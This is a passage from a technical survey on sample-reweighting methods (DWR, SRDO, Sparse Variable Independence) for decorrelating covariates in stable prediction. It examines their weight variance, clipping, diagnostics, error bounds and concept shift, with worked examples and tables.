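The lemma states this as an exact value, but its proof shows that it is an upper limit. The limit is reached when all 100 empty cells have Xⱼ = 1 and Xₖ = 0. Then 412 of the 512 cells with Xⱼ = 1 remain, and 256 of those (62%) have Xₖ = 1, compared with 50% of the cells with Xⱼ = 0. If the empty cells are spread evenly over the four combinations of Xⱼ and Xₖ, the imbalance for that pair is zero.

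Other weights can also do better. In the worst case, multiplying the weights of the 156 remaining cells with Xⱼ = 1 and Xₖ = 0 by 256/156 balances the pair again. Positive weights still cannot make all ten covariates fully independent, because even one empty cell rules that out.

The number of empty cells depends heavily on the distribution. If the ten covariates were independent coin flips, 10,000 samples would leave at least one cell empty only about 6% of the time. Theorem 6 of the same paper averages the imbalance over samples, treating every possible list of cell counts as equally likely. This amounts to averaging over all possible distributions of the covariates, including very uneven ones. Under this assumption, 10,000 samples leave an average of 95 cells empty, for which the formula gives an imbalance of about 0.11.

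With more covariates, the lemma soon gives no guarantee, because once half the cells are empty, its upper limit on imbalance is 1, the largest value possible. Kuang and colleagues ran simulations with 20 to 80 binary covariates and at most 4,000 samples. Even 20 covariates form 1,048,576 cells, so 4,000 samples leave at least 99.6% of them empty. Any success in those simulations must therefore come from balancing pairs of covariates, which needs far less data than balancing every combination.

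### Correlated normal covariates

Normal covariates satisfy overlap because their joint density is positive everywhere, but the weights can still be unusable. Let X₁ and X₂ be standard normal with correlation ρ. Under the target distribution, they are independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and variance v. Setting v = 1 keeps their original marginal distributions, as the product-of-marginals formula does.

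The quantity to calculate is the second moment of the weights, E[w²]. It determines the effective sample size, which is about n/E[w²] in a large sample. If p is the training density and q the target density, then w = q/p and

E[w²] = ∫ q²/p.

The integral is easier along the directions (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and (X₁ − X₂)/√2. In training these are independent, with variances 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ, and under the target both have variance v. The integral is therefore a product of two one-dimensional integrals. For a direction z with training variance λ, the integrand q²/p is

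√(2πλ)/(2πv) · exp(−z²/v + z²/(2λ)).

The exponent is negative only if v < 2λ. Otherwise the squared weights grow at least as fast as the data thin out, and the integral is infinite. If v < 2λ, the integral equals λ/√(v(2λ − v)). Multiplying the results for λ = 1 + ρ and λ = 1 − ρ gives

E[w²] = (1 − ρ²) / (v √((2(1 + ρ) − v)(2(1 − ρ) − v))).

For v = 1, the second moment is (1 − ρ²)/√(1 − 4ρ²), which is 1.4 at ρ = 0.4 and infinite from ρ = 0.5 upwards. The tighter of the two conditions for it to be finite is v < 2(1 − |ρ|), which a target with a small enough variance always meets. The second moment is smallest at v = (3 − √(1 + 8ρ²))/2, found by setting its derivative with respect to v to zero.

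| Correlation | E[w²] at v = 1 | v must be below | Best v | E[w²] at best v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 0.93 | 1.04 |
| 0.4 | 1.40 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| 0.5 | infinite | 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.27 |
| 0.8 | infinite | 0.4 | 0.26 | 2.02 |
| 0.9 | infinite | 0.2 | 0.13 | 2.88 |

The trouble comes from samples in which one covariate is high and the other low, because their weights can be very large. At ρ = 0.8 and v = 1, a sample at (1, −1) has weight 33 and a sample at (1.5, −1.5) has weight 4,862. Clipping the covariates to between −2 and 2, as Xu and colleagues do in their simulations, would bound these weights, but the weight just inside the corner (2, −2) would still be about 5.3 million.

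A narrower target makes the slopes harder to estimate, because the weighted data lie close to the centre, where the covariates vary less. Let σ² be the variance of the noise in Y. In the last row of the table, each slope has a noise variance of about 22σ²/n, compared with 5.3σ²/n for unweighted least squares.

Adding covariates makes the problem worse. For any number of standard normal covariates, the second moment is finite exactly when v is less than twice the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. Ten covariates with a correlation of 0.4 between every pair have a smallest eigenvalue of 0.6, so the second moment is finite at v = 1. But it is 22.6, compared with 1.4 for two covariates, so 10,000 samples carry only about as much information as 440.

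The simulations by Shen and colleagues use pairs of normal covariates with correlations of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. In all three cases, the exact weights their method tries to estimate have an infinite second moment. The method can still work because a classifier tends to produce less extreme weights than the exact ratio, but those weights don't make the covariates fully independent.

### Learning one weight per sample

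The first of the two standard methods is Decorrelated Weighting Regression, or DWR, from the 2020 paper by Kuang and colleagues. It treats the n sample weights as n free numbers. With the regression coefficients left out, so that the outcome cannot influence the weights, the procedure is:

1. Give every sample a weight of 1.
2. Compute the weighted covariance of every pair of covariates, square these covariances and add them up, together with the penalties on the weights.
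3. Change all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers this total, keeping them non-negative.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total stops falling.

Each round takes time proportional to np².

DWR can represent any set of weights on the training samples, but its objective does little to narrow down the choice. Yu and colleagues consider a stricter version that also fixes every weighted mean at zero. For ten covariates, this imposes 45 conditions on covariances, 10 on means and 1 on the total weight. With more than 56 samples, there are infinitely many solutions, if there are any. Most of them leave the covariates dependent in ways that covariances don't measure, as with V and S² earlier.

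Zero covariance in the training sample also isn't evidence that DWR has worked, because DWR fits its weights to produce that result. It fits a separate weight for each training observation rather than a function of the covariates, so it gives no weights for held-out samples.

### Learning weights with a classifier

The Sample Reweighted Decorrelation Operator, or SRDO, is the method of Shen and colleagues. It estimates the ratio between the product of the marginals and the joint distribution:

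1. Build an artificial dataset of n rows, drawing each value at random from the matching column of the real data. This keeps each covariate's distribution and breaks the links between covariates.
2. Label the artificial rows 1 and the real rows 0.
3. Train a classifier that outputs the probability of label 1 for any row.
4. Weight each real row by the odds, P(1|x)/P(0|x).
5. Divide the weights by their mean.

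The odds equal the required ratio because the two datasets have the same size. In the running example, S = 0 and V = 1 in 100 of the 3,000 real rows and in about 633 of the artificial rows. An accurate classifier gives such a row a probability of 633/733 = 0.864 of being artificial, so the odds are 6.33, which is the exact weight.

The weights SRDO can represent depend on the classifier. Logistic regression on the raw covariates fails because shuffling preserves every column's mean. The regression therefore finds no difference between the two datasets and gives every row a weight of 1, however dependent the covariates are. Adding the squares and pairwise products of the covariates is enough for jointly normal data. In the running example, these terms would still produce equal weights, because S and V depend on each other only through S², and the classifier needs the term S²V to detect this.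 A neural network can represent such terms without the analyst specifying them.

A classifier can also be too flexible. With continuous covariates, artificial rows almost never coincide with real ones, so a network that memorises its training rows can separate the two perfectly. The odds at the real rows are then close to zero and their relative sizes are arbitrary. Training the classifier on one part of the data and computing weights on another avoids this.

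Xu and colleagues recommend replacing the usual classification loss with least-squares importance fitting, which chooses w to minimise

E_train[w(X)²]/2 − E_target[w(X)].

The expected loss exceeds its minimum by half the mean squared error of the weights, so lowering the loss reduces this error. The loss at the true weights is −E[w²]/2. If E[w²] is infinite, as it is for normal covariates with ρ ≥ 0.5 and v = 1, the loss has no finite minimum, and the learned weights depend on the limits of the network and when training stops.

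Both methods can return different weights from different random starting points. Yu and colleagues average the weights from K runs, each with a different start, and split the expected squared error of the average into three parts: the squared bias, the variance of one run divided by K, and (K − 1)/K times the covariance between runs. If one run has a variance of 1 and any two runs have a covariance of 0.3, averaging ten runs reduces the variance to 0.1 + 0.27 = 0.37, and no number of runs can bring it below 0.3. Averaging doesn't reduce the bias, so it can't make up for a classifier that lacks the terms it needs.

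### Distance covariance and decorrelating one covariate at a time

Statisticians who study treatments with continuous doses have a related problem, which is to find weights that make the dose independent of the patients' other covariates. Huling, Greifer and Chen (2021), in *Independence weights for causal inference with continuous treatments*, note that earlier methods remove correlations between moments the analyst chooses. Dependence remains if an important moment is left out, and the weights become unstable if too many are included. Huling, Greifer and Chen instead minimise a modified distance covariance, so the analyst doesn't have to choose moments.

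The standard squared distance covariance of A and B uses three independent draws of the pair, marked here by primes:

E|A − A′||B − B′| + E|A − A′| · E|B − B′| − 2E|A − A′||B − B″|.

For variables A and B with finite means, the squared distance covariance is zero exactly when A and B are independent. In the running example, S and V have zero covariance under equal weights, but their squared distance covariance is 0.126. The squared distance covariance is zero under independence weights.

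Huling and colleagues prove that their weights make dose independent of the covariates as the sample grows, but the covariates can stay dependent on each other. Decorrelating all the covariates would require a sum of dependence measures, one for X₂ and X₁, one for X₃ and the pair (X₁, X₂), and so on. If all of these measures are zero, the covariates are mutually independent.

Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025), in *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, argue that decorrelating all covariates at once is often infeasible when many of them are correlated. They compute separate weights for each covariate, P(xⱼ)/P(xⱼ|x₋ⱼ), where x₋ⱼ denotes the values of all the other covariates. These weights make xⱼ independent of the rest. The proof about zero coefficients requires only this independence for xⱼ, so an analyst could test each covariate separately by regressing on it alone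 with its own weights.

Separate weights can have a larger second moment than full decorrelation weights, though. For normal covariates, their second moment follows the two-variable formula with v = 1, where ρ is now the correlation between Xⱼ and its best linear prediction from the others. With ten covariates and pairwise correlations of 0.4, that correlation is 0.59, so the second moment is infinite. For full decorrelation on the same data, it is 22.6. The two differ because separate weights keep the other nine covariates correlated. The target distribution therefore includes many samples in which those nine are all high while Xⱼ is low, and such samples are extremely rare in training.

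### What clipping does

Analysts often limit extreme weights by lowering every weight above a cap to the cap. This makes the estimates less noisy but the decorrelation less complete. The table shows the effect in the running example, with effective sample sizes for 10,000 samples.

| Cap | Coefficient on V | Squared distance covariance of S and V | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 3,900 |
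| 5 | 0.025 | 0.0006 | 4,400 |
| 3 | 0.094 | 0.008 | 5,700 |
| 2 | 0.171 | 0.024 | 7,400 |
| Equal weights | 0.383 | 0.126 | 10,000 |

A cap of 5 does little harm, while a cap of 2 restores almost half of V's original coefficient. The covariance of S and V is zero in every row, so all five weightings would pass a correlation check.

Fröhlich and colleagues instead have the analyst choose a minimum effective sample size. Their algorithm then finds the highest cap that meets it and spreads the excess weight evenly over the other samples. This minimum is easier to choose than a cap because most analysts have some idea how many samples their regression needs. But it limits only the noise, not the dependence that remains after clipping, so the analyst has to measure that dependence.

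Huling and colleagues point out that clipping also changes the distribution that the weighted data represent. This would be harmless for selecting covariates if they were still independent under the new distribution, but they generally are not.

### Diagnosing a set of weights

The easiest check is to compare the matrix of weighted correlations with the unweighted one, as Kuang and colleagues do in their plots. This can show that the weighting failed, but not that it succeeded. Even for linear decorrelation, the correlations have to be quite small when there are many covariates. Shen and colleagues note that if no weighted correlation among p covariates exceeds ξ in absolute value, the smallest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix is at least 1 − (p − 1)ξ. With ten covariates, this bound is 0.55 if the correlations are at most 0.05, but if they can reach 0.12 the bound is negative and guarantees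 nothing.

The analyst should also check the weighted variances. DWR penalises covariances, and a covariate's covariances with all the others shrink when the weights concentrate on samples where it barely varies. The regression then has little information about that covariate's slope.

A dependence test on the weighted data can find dependence that correlations miss. The analyst can compute the weighted distance covariance, or train a new classifier to tell the weighted real rows from shuffled rows and check whether it beats chance on held-out rows. Either test should differ from the one that produced the weights. To judge whether a value is large, the analyst can recompute it many times with the columns shuffled and the weights left attached to the rows. This gives only a rough benchmark, because the weights depend on the covariates in the real data but not in the shuffled data. With a small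 effective sample, a test can easily miss dependence that matters.

The fit depends most on the samples with the largest weights. In the running example, the samples with S = 0 and V = 1 are 3.3% of the data but carry 21% of the weight. Recording errors in a few of them would distort the regression far more than its nominal sample size suggests. Such samples are worth inspecting individually, since a rare combination of values is sometimes a typing mistake.

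For weights with any mean, Kish's formula gives the effective sample size as

(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

*Inverse Probability Weighting in a Post-Bayesian World* (2026) applies the formula to weights from a classifier and notes that the effective sample size shrinks when few observed points resemble the target.

Equal weights give the highest possible effective sample size but do nothing to reduce dependence, so a high value is not evidence of independence. The effective sample size is only useful alongside a measure of the remaining dependence. It can also be high when the true second moment of the weights is infinite, because the mean squared weight in any finite sample is finite. One way to detect this is to compute the effective sample size as a share of n for subsets of increasing size. The share levels off if the second moment is finite and tends to keep falling if it is infinite.

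The overall effective sample size can be much larger than that of one group. *Early Assessment Submission and Subsequent Course Outcome* (2026) reports diagnostics for a study of 1,820 students, of whom 196 formed the comparison group. Standard inverse-probability weights reached a maximum of 38.6 and left an effective sample of about 510, with only 134 in the comparison group. Some covariates were still visibly unbalanced. A second set of weights, which favours students who could plausibly have been in either group, raised the effective sample sizes to 650 overall and 192 in the comparison group, and almost removed the measured imbalance. It did so by changing the population that the results describe, much as a narrower target makes independence weights usable for correlated normal covariates.

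When the effective sample is too small, *proxymate* suggests labelling more data where it is needed, narrowing the target or running a sensitivity analysis. For decorrelation, the added data should contain rare combinations, such as patients with a high value on one test and a low value on another that usually rises with it. The analyst can also merge covariates that measure nearly the same thing. If two blood-pressure readings have a correlation of 0.95, averaging them keeps most of the information and removes the pair that would need the most extreme weights. The analyst then can't tell which reading is stable, but this would be hard to determine from such similar readings anyway.

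## Bounding the error with finite data and imperfect weights

With a finite sample and imperfect weights, the coefficients of unstable covariates are at best close to zero. Theorem 5.3 of Xu and colleagues bounds how far the estimated coefficients can be from their ideal values. The bound separates errors that more data will remove from those that only better weights will remove, but it is too loose to use for choosing a sample size.

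### The theorem and its assumptions

Let w be the exact weights and ŵ the learned ones. The theorem compares b̂, the coefficients from n samples with learned weights, to b*, the coefficients from unlimited data with exact weights. Besides strict positivity, it makes six assumptions:

| Assumption | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5.1 | No covariate vector is longer than B |
| 5.2 | The linear fit under exact weights never misses the expected outcome by more than C |
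| 5.3 | The noise in Y has tails no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation σ |
| 5.4 | The smallest eigenvalue of E[w(X)XXᵀ], written Λ, is above zero |
| 5.5 | The root mean squared error of the learned weights, ε, is below Λ/√E‖X‖⁴ |
| 5.6 | No learned weight exceeds U |

Let D = Λ − ε√E‖X‖⁴, which Assumption 5.5 makes positive. For d covariates and a confidence setting t, which must exceed both 0 and 2.6 − log d, the theorem requires

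n ≥ 6UB²(log d + t)/D.

Then, with probability at least 1 − 3e⁻ᵗ,

‖b̂ − b*‖² ≤ 4Uσ²(d + 2√(td) + 2t)/(nD) + 8UB²C²(1 + ε)(1 + √(8t))²/(nD²) + 4ε²M/D² + o(1/n).

The σ² term comes from noise in the outcome. It grows with U because a few heavily weighted samples can dominate the fit when U is large. The C² term comes from misspecification. The part of the outcome that the line leaves out acts like extra noise because its average varies from one dataset to the next. Both terms shrink in proportion to 1/n.

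The ε² term comes from errors in the weights and does not contain n, so more samples reduce it only if they also improve the weights. The constant M depends on the exact weights and on the distribution of X and Y.

Under independence weights, b* is zero for every unstable covariate, so the bound limits the size of V's coefficients. But b* can also be zero for stable covariates, as the example Y = X₁X₂ showed, so the bound doesn't guarantee finding them, contrary to Xu and colleagues' interpretation.

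### The two distances in the proof

The proof introduces a third set of coefficients, b̄, from unlimited data with the learned weights. Then

‖b̂ − b*‖ ≤ ‖b̂ − b̄‖ + ‖b̄ − b*‖.

The distance from b̂ to b̄ is only sampling error, because both use the same weights. The proof bounds it by adapting Hsu, Kakade and Zhang's analysis of ordinary least squares. The minimum sample size keeps the sample weighted covariance matrix just close enough to its population value to be invertible. At that size, the matrix's relative error can reach 0.93, which could multiply the noise term by about 14. The theorem includes this factor in its o(1/n) term, so the explicit terms are reliable only when n is well above the minimum.

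This part of the proof also treats ŵ as a fixed function, which is correct if the analyst learns the weights on one part of the data and runs the regression on another. DWR can't be used this way, because it produces weights only for the samples it was fitted to. The proof also applies the bound C to the fit under learned weights, although Assumption 5.2 covers only the fit under the exact weights. Adding B‖b̄ − b*‖ to C fixes this.

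The distance from b̄ to b* is the effect of imperfect weights. The coefficients solve linear equations with matrix E[wXXᵀ] and right-hand side E[wXY]. Replacing w with ŵ changes the matrix by at most ε√E‖X‖⁴ and the right-hand side by at most ε√E‖XY‖². The matrix's smallest eigenvalue could therefore fall from Λ to D, and if D were zero or negative, the proof would not show that the matrix is invertible.

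Bounding the two changes separately is wasteful because they partly cancel. Let r(X) = m(X) − b*·X be the part of the expected outcome that the ideal line misses, and let Σ_ŵ = E[ŵ(X)XXᵀ]. Subtracting one set of equations from the other gives

b̄ − b* = Σ_ŵ⁻¹ E[(ŵ(X) − w(X)) X r(X)].

So errors in the weights matter only where the line misses the expected outcome. If the linear model is correct, r is zero and the weights have no effect, as the previous sections found, yet the theorem's weight term stays positive. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns the identity into a tighter bound,

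‖b̄ − b*‖ ≤ ε√E[‖X‖²r(X)²] / λ_min(Σ_ŵ),

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. This bound holds for any ε as long as Σ_ŵ has an inverse.

The running example, Y = S + S², shows the difference. The values in the table are for unlimited data and clipped weights, with the intercept included as the coefficient of a constant column.

| Cap on the weights | Weight error ε | Limit from Theorem 5.3 | Limit from the tighter bound | Actual error, ‖b̄ − b*‖ |
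|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.243 | about 300 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.632 | none | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.901 | none | 1.27 | 0.17 |
| Equal weights | 1.257 | none | 1.36 | 0.40 |

Assumption 5.5 requires ε to be below 0.246 here. A cap of 5 barely meets this, and D is then so close to zero that the theorem's error bound is useless. The other rows violate the assumption, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but weights can work well without meeting it. A cap of 3, for example, still removes three quarters of V's original coefficient.

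### The bound in the published simulations

The simulations by Xu and colleagues have ten covariates clipped to between −2 and 2, so B² = 10 × 4 = 40. The stable covariates have the smallest variance, about 0.66 after clipping, and this is Λ if the weights make all covariates independent without changing their variances. Suppose no weight exceeds 10, and let t = 3, which gives a confidence of at least 85%. Even with perfect weights, the theorem then requires

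n ≥ 6 × 10 × 40 × (2.30 + 3)/0.66 ≈ 19,000.

The experiments used 10,000 samples and capped the SRDO weights at 5, 10 or 20. The required sample size is proportional to the cap. A cap of 5 lowers it to about 9,600, just within the number used, but a lower cap also makes the weights less accurate.

The limit on weight error is even harder to meet. The mean fourth power of the covariate vector's length is about 73, so ε must be below 0.66/√73 ≈ 0.08 for weights that average 1. If every pair of covariates were independent except one pair of normal covariates with a correlation of 0.08, leaving all weights equal to 1 would already reach this limit. At half the limit, D is half of Λ and the required sample size doubles to about 38,000.

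These figures describe the covariates before the selection step that ties two unstable covariates to the outcome. At a selection strength of 2.5, the variance of those two falls to about 0.34. Weights that preserve the training variances, as SRDO's are meant to, then need about 37,000 samples and an error below about 0.05.

The exact weights also become very large. A sample in which one of the two covariates is 1 and the other is −1 passes the selection with a probability of at most 2.5⁻²⁰, or about 1 in 90 million. A weight capped at 10 is far below the exact weight for such a sample. The simulations therefore fall outside the theorem's conditions and do not test the bound.

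Even if the conditions held, the bound would not be informative. In the simulation that adds S₁S₂S₃/4 to a linear outcome, the linear model can differ from the expected outcome by up to C = 2. With the figures from before selection, perfect weights and 20,000 samples, the bound on ‖b̂ − b*‖ is about 7, while the true coefficient vector has length 1.45. Almost all of the bound comes from the misspecification term.

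An error below 1/6 would let the analyst separate S from V with a single threshold, because the smallest stable coefficient is 1/3. The printed bound guarantees this only from about 37 million samples. An intermediate step in the proof has the weighted mean square of the omitted part, 0.018, where the printed bound has C² = 4. Using that step reduces the requirement to about 170,000 samples. Both figures ignore the o(1/n) terms.

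### The trade-off between bias and variance

Shen and colleagues had already described the cost of weighting more simply. They allow an omitted part of size at most δ and write γ̃² for the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix after weighting. Their estimate of the total error in the coefficients is

O(δ/γ̃) + O(√E[w²] σ/(γ̃√n)).

The first part is bias from misspecification, and the second is the effect of noise. Reducing collinearity raises γ̃, which reduces both parts, but it usually requires uneven weights, which raise E[w²]. Only the noise part shrinks with n, so weighting becomes more attractive as the sample grows.

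Take two standard normal covariates with correlation 0.9 and δ = 0.1. Without weights, γ̃ is 0.316. Weights that keep the original variances have an infinite second moment, so the analyst might choose the narrower target with variance 0.13, for which E[w²] is 2.88. With all constants set to 1, the estimates are

0.316 + 3.16σ/√n without weights, and 0.275 + 4.66σ/√n with them.

For σ = 1, the weights help only above about 1,300 samples, and they lower the bias bound by just 13%. The narrow target keeps the weights usable, but the covariates vary so little under it that small omitted effects still distort the slopes. The narrow target is more useful for selecting covariates, because independence makes V's coefficient zero whatever the target's variance.

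The noise part is only a rough guide, because large weights can fall on the samples that determine the least certain slope, making the error larger than the formula gives. If the noise has the same variance everywhere, replacing E[w²] with the largest weight gives a limit that always holds.

### Leftover dependence as a cost in risk

For binary covariates and outcomes, Theorem 7 of Kuang and colleagues (2018) bounds the expected loss instead of the coefficients. It measures leftover dependence by comparing the weighted frequency of each combination x with the frequency that independence would give:

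I = Σₓ |P_w(x) − P_w(x₁) P_w(x₂) … P_w(x_p)|.

Let L be the expected loss when the covariates are independent with the weighted marginals, f̂ the fitted model and f* the best model the method allows. With probability at least 1 − η,

L(f̂) ≤ L(f*) + R + 3√(log(2/η)/(2n)) + 2L_max I,

where L_max is the largest expected loss any allowed model can have at any x. R measures how flexible the model is, and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. It grows with the number of network layers, their widths and the permitted size of the parameters. The theorem covers a version of the method that freezes the weights partway through training and then updates only the network and the regression.

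The last term shrinks only if the weights leave less dependence among the covariates. In the running example, I is 0.71 with equal weights and 0.048 with a cap of 5, so the last term is 1.42 and 0.095 times L_max, respectively. Since no loss can exceed L_max, the bound is informative only when I is below 0.5.

When there are many covariates, I is almost always too large. With 20 binary covariates and 4,000 samples, one of the sizes in the paper's simulations, at least 99.6% of the possible combinations of covariate values never occur in the sample. If the weights split each covariate evenly, I is then at least 1.99 and the last term is almost four times L_max.

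The flexibility term is also too large. For one encoding layer with all parameter limits set to 1, R is about 4.5, but the logistic loss of such a model can't exceed 1.31. Leftover dependence is a separate source of error, as the theorem states, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee for a model of this size.

### Why V needs to be independent only of S

The bounds show what makes decorrelation expensive: large weights raise the noise, and capping them leaves errors in the weights. One way to reduce this cost is to decorrelate less. To remove V, the weights need only make V as a group independent of S as a group, which the following weights achieve:

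w(s, v) = P(s) P(v) / P(s, v).

As shown earlier, V's coefficients are then zero even if the covariates within each group stay correlated.

Weights that separate only S from V can leave a much larger effective sample size than weights that make all covariates independent. Suppose five stable covariates are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. One unstable normal covariate has a correlation of 0.4 with the best linear combination of them, and nothing else links S and V. Full independence weights that keep the original variances have an infinite second moment. Weights that separate only S from V have a second moment of 1.4, so 10,000 samples give an effective sample size of about 7,100.

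Computing these weights requires knowing which covariates belong to S, which is what the analyst is trying to find out. A wrong grouping can make the weights useless. In the running example, putting S and V in the same group leaves no dependence between groups to remove, so every weight is 1 and V keeps its coefficient of 0.383. Full decorrelation avoids this problem by decorrelating every pair of covariates, including pairs that could safely stay correlated. An earlier remedy decorrelates groups of covariates, but Yu and colleagues point out that it needs environment labels to form the groups.

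### Alternating selection and reweighting

Sparse Variable Independence, which Yu and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates S and the weights in turn:

1. Learn sample weights that reduce the covariance of every pair of covariates, as DWR does.
2. Fit a weighted regression in which each covariate passes through a random gate between 0 and 1. A penalty on the probability that gates are open pushes the regression to use few covariates. The centre of each gate, μᵢ, serves as the estimated probability that covariate i is stable.
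3. Average the recent values of μᵢ and multiply the covariance of each pair by 1 − μᵢμⱼ, so that pairs of probably stable covariates count less.
4. Learn new weights and repeat.
5. Keep the covariates whose μᵢ exceeds a threshold, and train a new model on them.

The paper's theorem concerns the lasso, not this loop. As noted earlier, the lasso can select correctly if the correlations between S and V are weak enough. The exact condition is that every entry of

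|Cov(V, S) Cov(S)⁻¹ sign(β_S)|

must stay below 1 by a fixed margin, where sign(β_S) lists the signs of the stable coefficients. The lasso penalty must also grow faster than √n and slower than n. Then the probability that the lasso drops all of V and gives every stable covariate the right sign approaches 1 as the sample grows. As the running example showed, the omitted part of the outcome must also be uncorrelated with V, which the theorem does not state.

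Keeping S correlated can make this condition harder to meet. Suppose two standardised stable covariates have coefficients of opposite sign, and V has correlations c₁ and c₂ with them. If the stable covariates are uncorrelated, the condition is |c₁ − c₂| < 1. If their correlation is 0.9, it tightens to |c₁ − c₂| < 0.1. When the coefficients have the same sign, the same correlation loosens the condition from |c₁ + c₂| < 1 to |c₁ + c₂| < 1.9. The method therefore makes the weights less noisy, but its condition may be stricter, depending on signs the analyst does not know.

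The loop can also reinforce an early mistake. If S has μ = 0.95 and V wrongly gets μ = 0.9, the multiplier for their covariance is 0.145. The objective squares this multiplier, which cuts the penalty by 98%. The next weights may then leave S and V correlated, making V look useful again. Averaging μ over several rounds smooths out brief errors but not persistent ones. Yu and colleagues have no proof that the loop converges and show convergence only in simulations.

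The outcome influences the weights here only through one probability per covariate. This is safer than fitting weights and coefficients together, because the procedure cannot shrink a sample's weight just because that sample's error is large. The non-linear version uses SRDO weights and does not loop, because there is no simple way to use the estimated probabilities when each column is shuffled separately.

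### Averaging several sets of weights

Sample Weight Averaging (Yu et al., 2025) runs a weighting method K times with different random starts and averages the resulting weights before fitting one regression. The runs can be done in parallel and require outcomes or environment labels only if that method does.

Averaging solutions makes sense only if their average is also a solution. The paper proves this for a version of DWR that fixes every weighted mean at zero. The covariance of Xⱼ and Xₖ is then Σ wᵢxᵢⱼxᵢₖ divided by n, which is linear in the weights, so if two sets of weights make it zero, their average does too. Without fixed means, averaging can bring correlation back, as an earlier example showed.

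For SRDO, the proof assumes least-squares importance fitting and a weighting function that is linear in its parameters. The solutions again form a convex set, but they all give the real training samples the same weights, so averaging them changes nothing. This is because the loss contains the sum of squared weights on those samples. If two solutions weighted any sample differently, their average would have a lower loss than either, which is impossible when both are minima. Any benefit from averaging must therefore come from networks that are not linear in their parameters, or from runs that stop before reaching a minimum.

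Splitting the weight error into bias, variance and covariance between runs shows how much averaging the runs can help. All runs use the same dataset, so if their starting points are independent, the covariance between runs equals the variance caused by the dataset. Averaging removes the variance caused by the starting points but leaves this covariance unchanged.

The paper then puts the error of the averaged weights into the bound of Xu and colleagues, showing that more accurate weights tighten the bound on the coefficient error. It doesn't show that averaging makes the weights accurate enough for the bound to apply. In the earlier example, averaging ten runs reduced the variance of the weights from 1 to 0.37. In the simulation design above, the bound applies only if the weights have a mean squared error of at most about 0.006. Even with no bias, the error of the averaged weights would be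 about sixty times that.

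## Checking that the outcome's dependence on the covariates stays fixed

Exact weights and unlimited data give the right coefficients for the training distribution. The predictor carries over to a new environment only if the outcome depends on the covariates in the same way there. Weights based on the covariates cannot correct a predictor for a change in that dependence.

### What the proofs assume

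Let m_tr(x) and m_te(x) be the expected outcome at x in training and at test. By the earlier decomposition of squared error, concept shift adds

E_te[(m_te(X) − m_tr(X))²]

to the test error of a predictor that has learned m_tr perfectly. Neither more training data nor better weights reduce this cost, which is zero if E[Y|X] stays the same.

The founding papers differ in how much they hold fixed:

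| Paper | What stays the same in every environment |
|---|---|
| Kuang and colleagues, 2018 | The distribution of Y given S, with V adding nothing |
| Shen and colleagues, 2019 | The linear part of the outcome; the remainder can change but never exceeds δ in size |
| Kuang and colleagues, 2020 | The expected outcome given S, with V adding nothing |
| Xu and colleagues, 2022 | The distribution of Y given X, and the support of X |

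Shen and colleagues therefore allow some concept shift, since the expected outcome at any x can move by up to 2δ.

Kuang and colleagues suggest in both papers that independence within each environment is enough to justify their assumption. In 2018 they required the noise in Y to be independent of V given S, and of S given V. In 2020 they required Y to be independent of V given S. Neither condition prevents the relationship between Y and S from changing between environments. If the noise is one unit higher for everyone in a new environment, all these independences still hold, but the outcome at each value of S has changed. The 2018 paper also gives a stronger condition that does rule this out, namely that the noise has the same distribution in every environment and at every value of S.

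### Right covariates, wrong function

In the running example, suppose the outcome at test is S − S² instead of S + S². S is still the only covariate that matters, so the analyst has selected the right covariate. But a flexible model refitted on S alone has learned S + S², so its predictions are off by 2S², and its mean squared error is 4E[S⁴] = 8/3.

| Predictor | Error in training | Error with Y = S − S² | Same, with the link between S and V also reversed |
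|---|---|---|---|
| S + S², refitted on S | 0 | 2.667 | 2.667 |
| Weighted line, 0.667 + S | 0.222 | 2.000 | 2.000 |
| Unweighted line, 0.565 + S + 0.383V | 0.086 | 2.408 | 1.361 |
| Always 0 | 1.333 | 1.333 | 1.333 |

The predictor with no error in training now has the largest error, and always predicting 0 beats all three fitted models. Decorrelation still keeps the error from changing with V (the entries in the first two rows are equal), but that error is high.

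An analyst who knows S needs fewer labelled test samples for the repair, because there are three means to re-estimate instead of six. If the noise has variance 1, about 30 labelled samples reduce the added error from 8/3 to about 0.1.

### Covariates that the outcome causes

Concept shift is harder to notice when it comes from a covariate that looks useful. Let S, ε and η be independent standard normal variables, with

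Y = S + ε and V = Y + η.

V is an effect of Y, as a symptom is an effect of a disease. Given S, the outcome has mean S and variance 1, and V is a measurement of Y with noise of variance 1. The best estimate gives the two equal weight:

E[Y|S, V] = S/2 + V/2.

V therefore belongs to the minimal stable variable set. The linear model is also correct, so V keeps its coefficient of 1/2 under any positive weights that depend on S and V, including independence weights. Decorrelation thus selects the minimal stable variable set, as its own definition requires.

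Now suppose V = −Y + η at test. The expected outcome becomes S/2 − V/2, so the old predictor differs from it by V, which has variance 3. The old predictor's error rises from 0.5 to 3.5, while a predictor that uses S alone has an error of 1 in both environments.

A smaller change can leave V useful. If V = aY + η at test, the old predictor's error is 1.5 − 1.5a + a²/2. This is below 1, the error without V, as long as a is between 0.38 and 2.62. So the link can lose more than half its strength before the analyst would have done better without V.

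Many spurious features have this form. Coloured MNIST, a standard test dataset for image classifiers, consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green according to their label. Such a feature does less harm when S predicts Y well without it. If ε has variance 0.1 instead of 1, V's coefficient falls to 0.091, and reversing the link raises the error only to 0.160, compared with 0.1 for S alone. If S determines Y exactly, V adds nothing and its coefficient is zero. A sofa can therefore be an unstable covariate in cat photographs even if owners like to photograph their cats on sofas, provided that the ears, nose and whiskers determine whether the animal is a cat. In Coloured MNIST, the label disagrees with the digit's shape a quarter of the time, so colour can add information about the label.

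### Two causal stories for the same data

The training data cannot show that V is the effect and S the cause. Suppose instead that V causes Y and Y causes S:

V has variance 3, Y = 2V/3 + ε′, S = Y/2 + η′,

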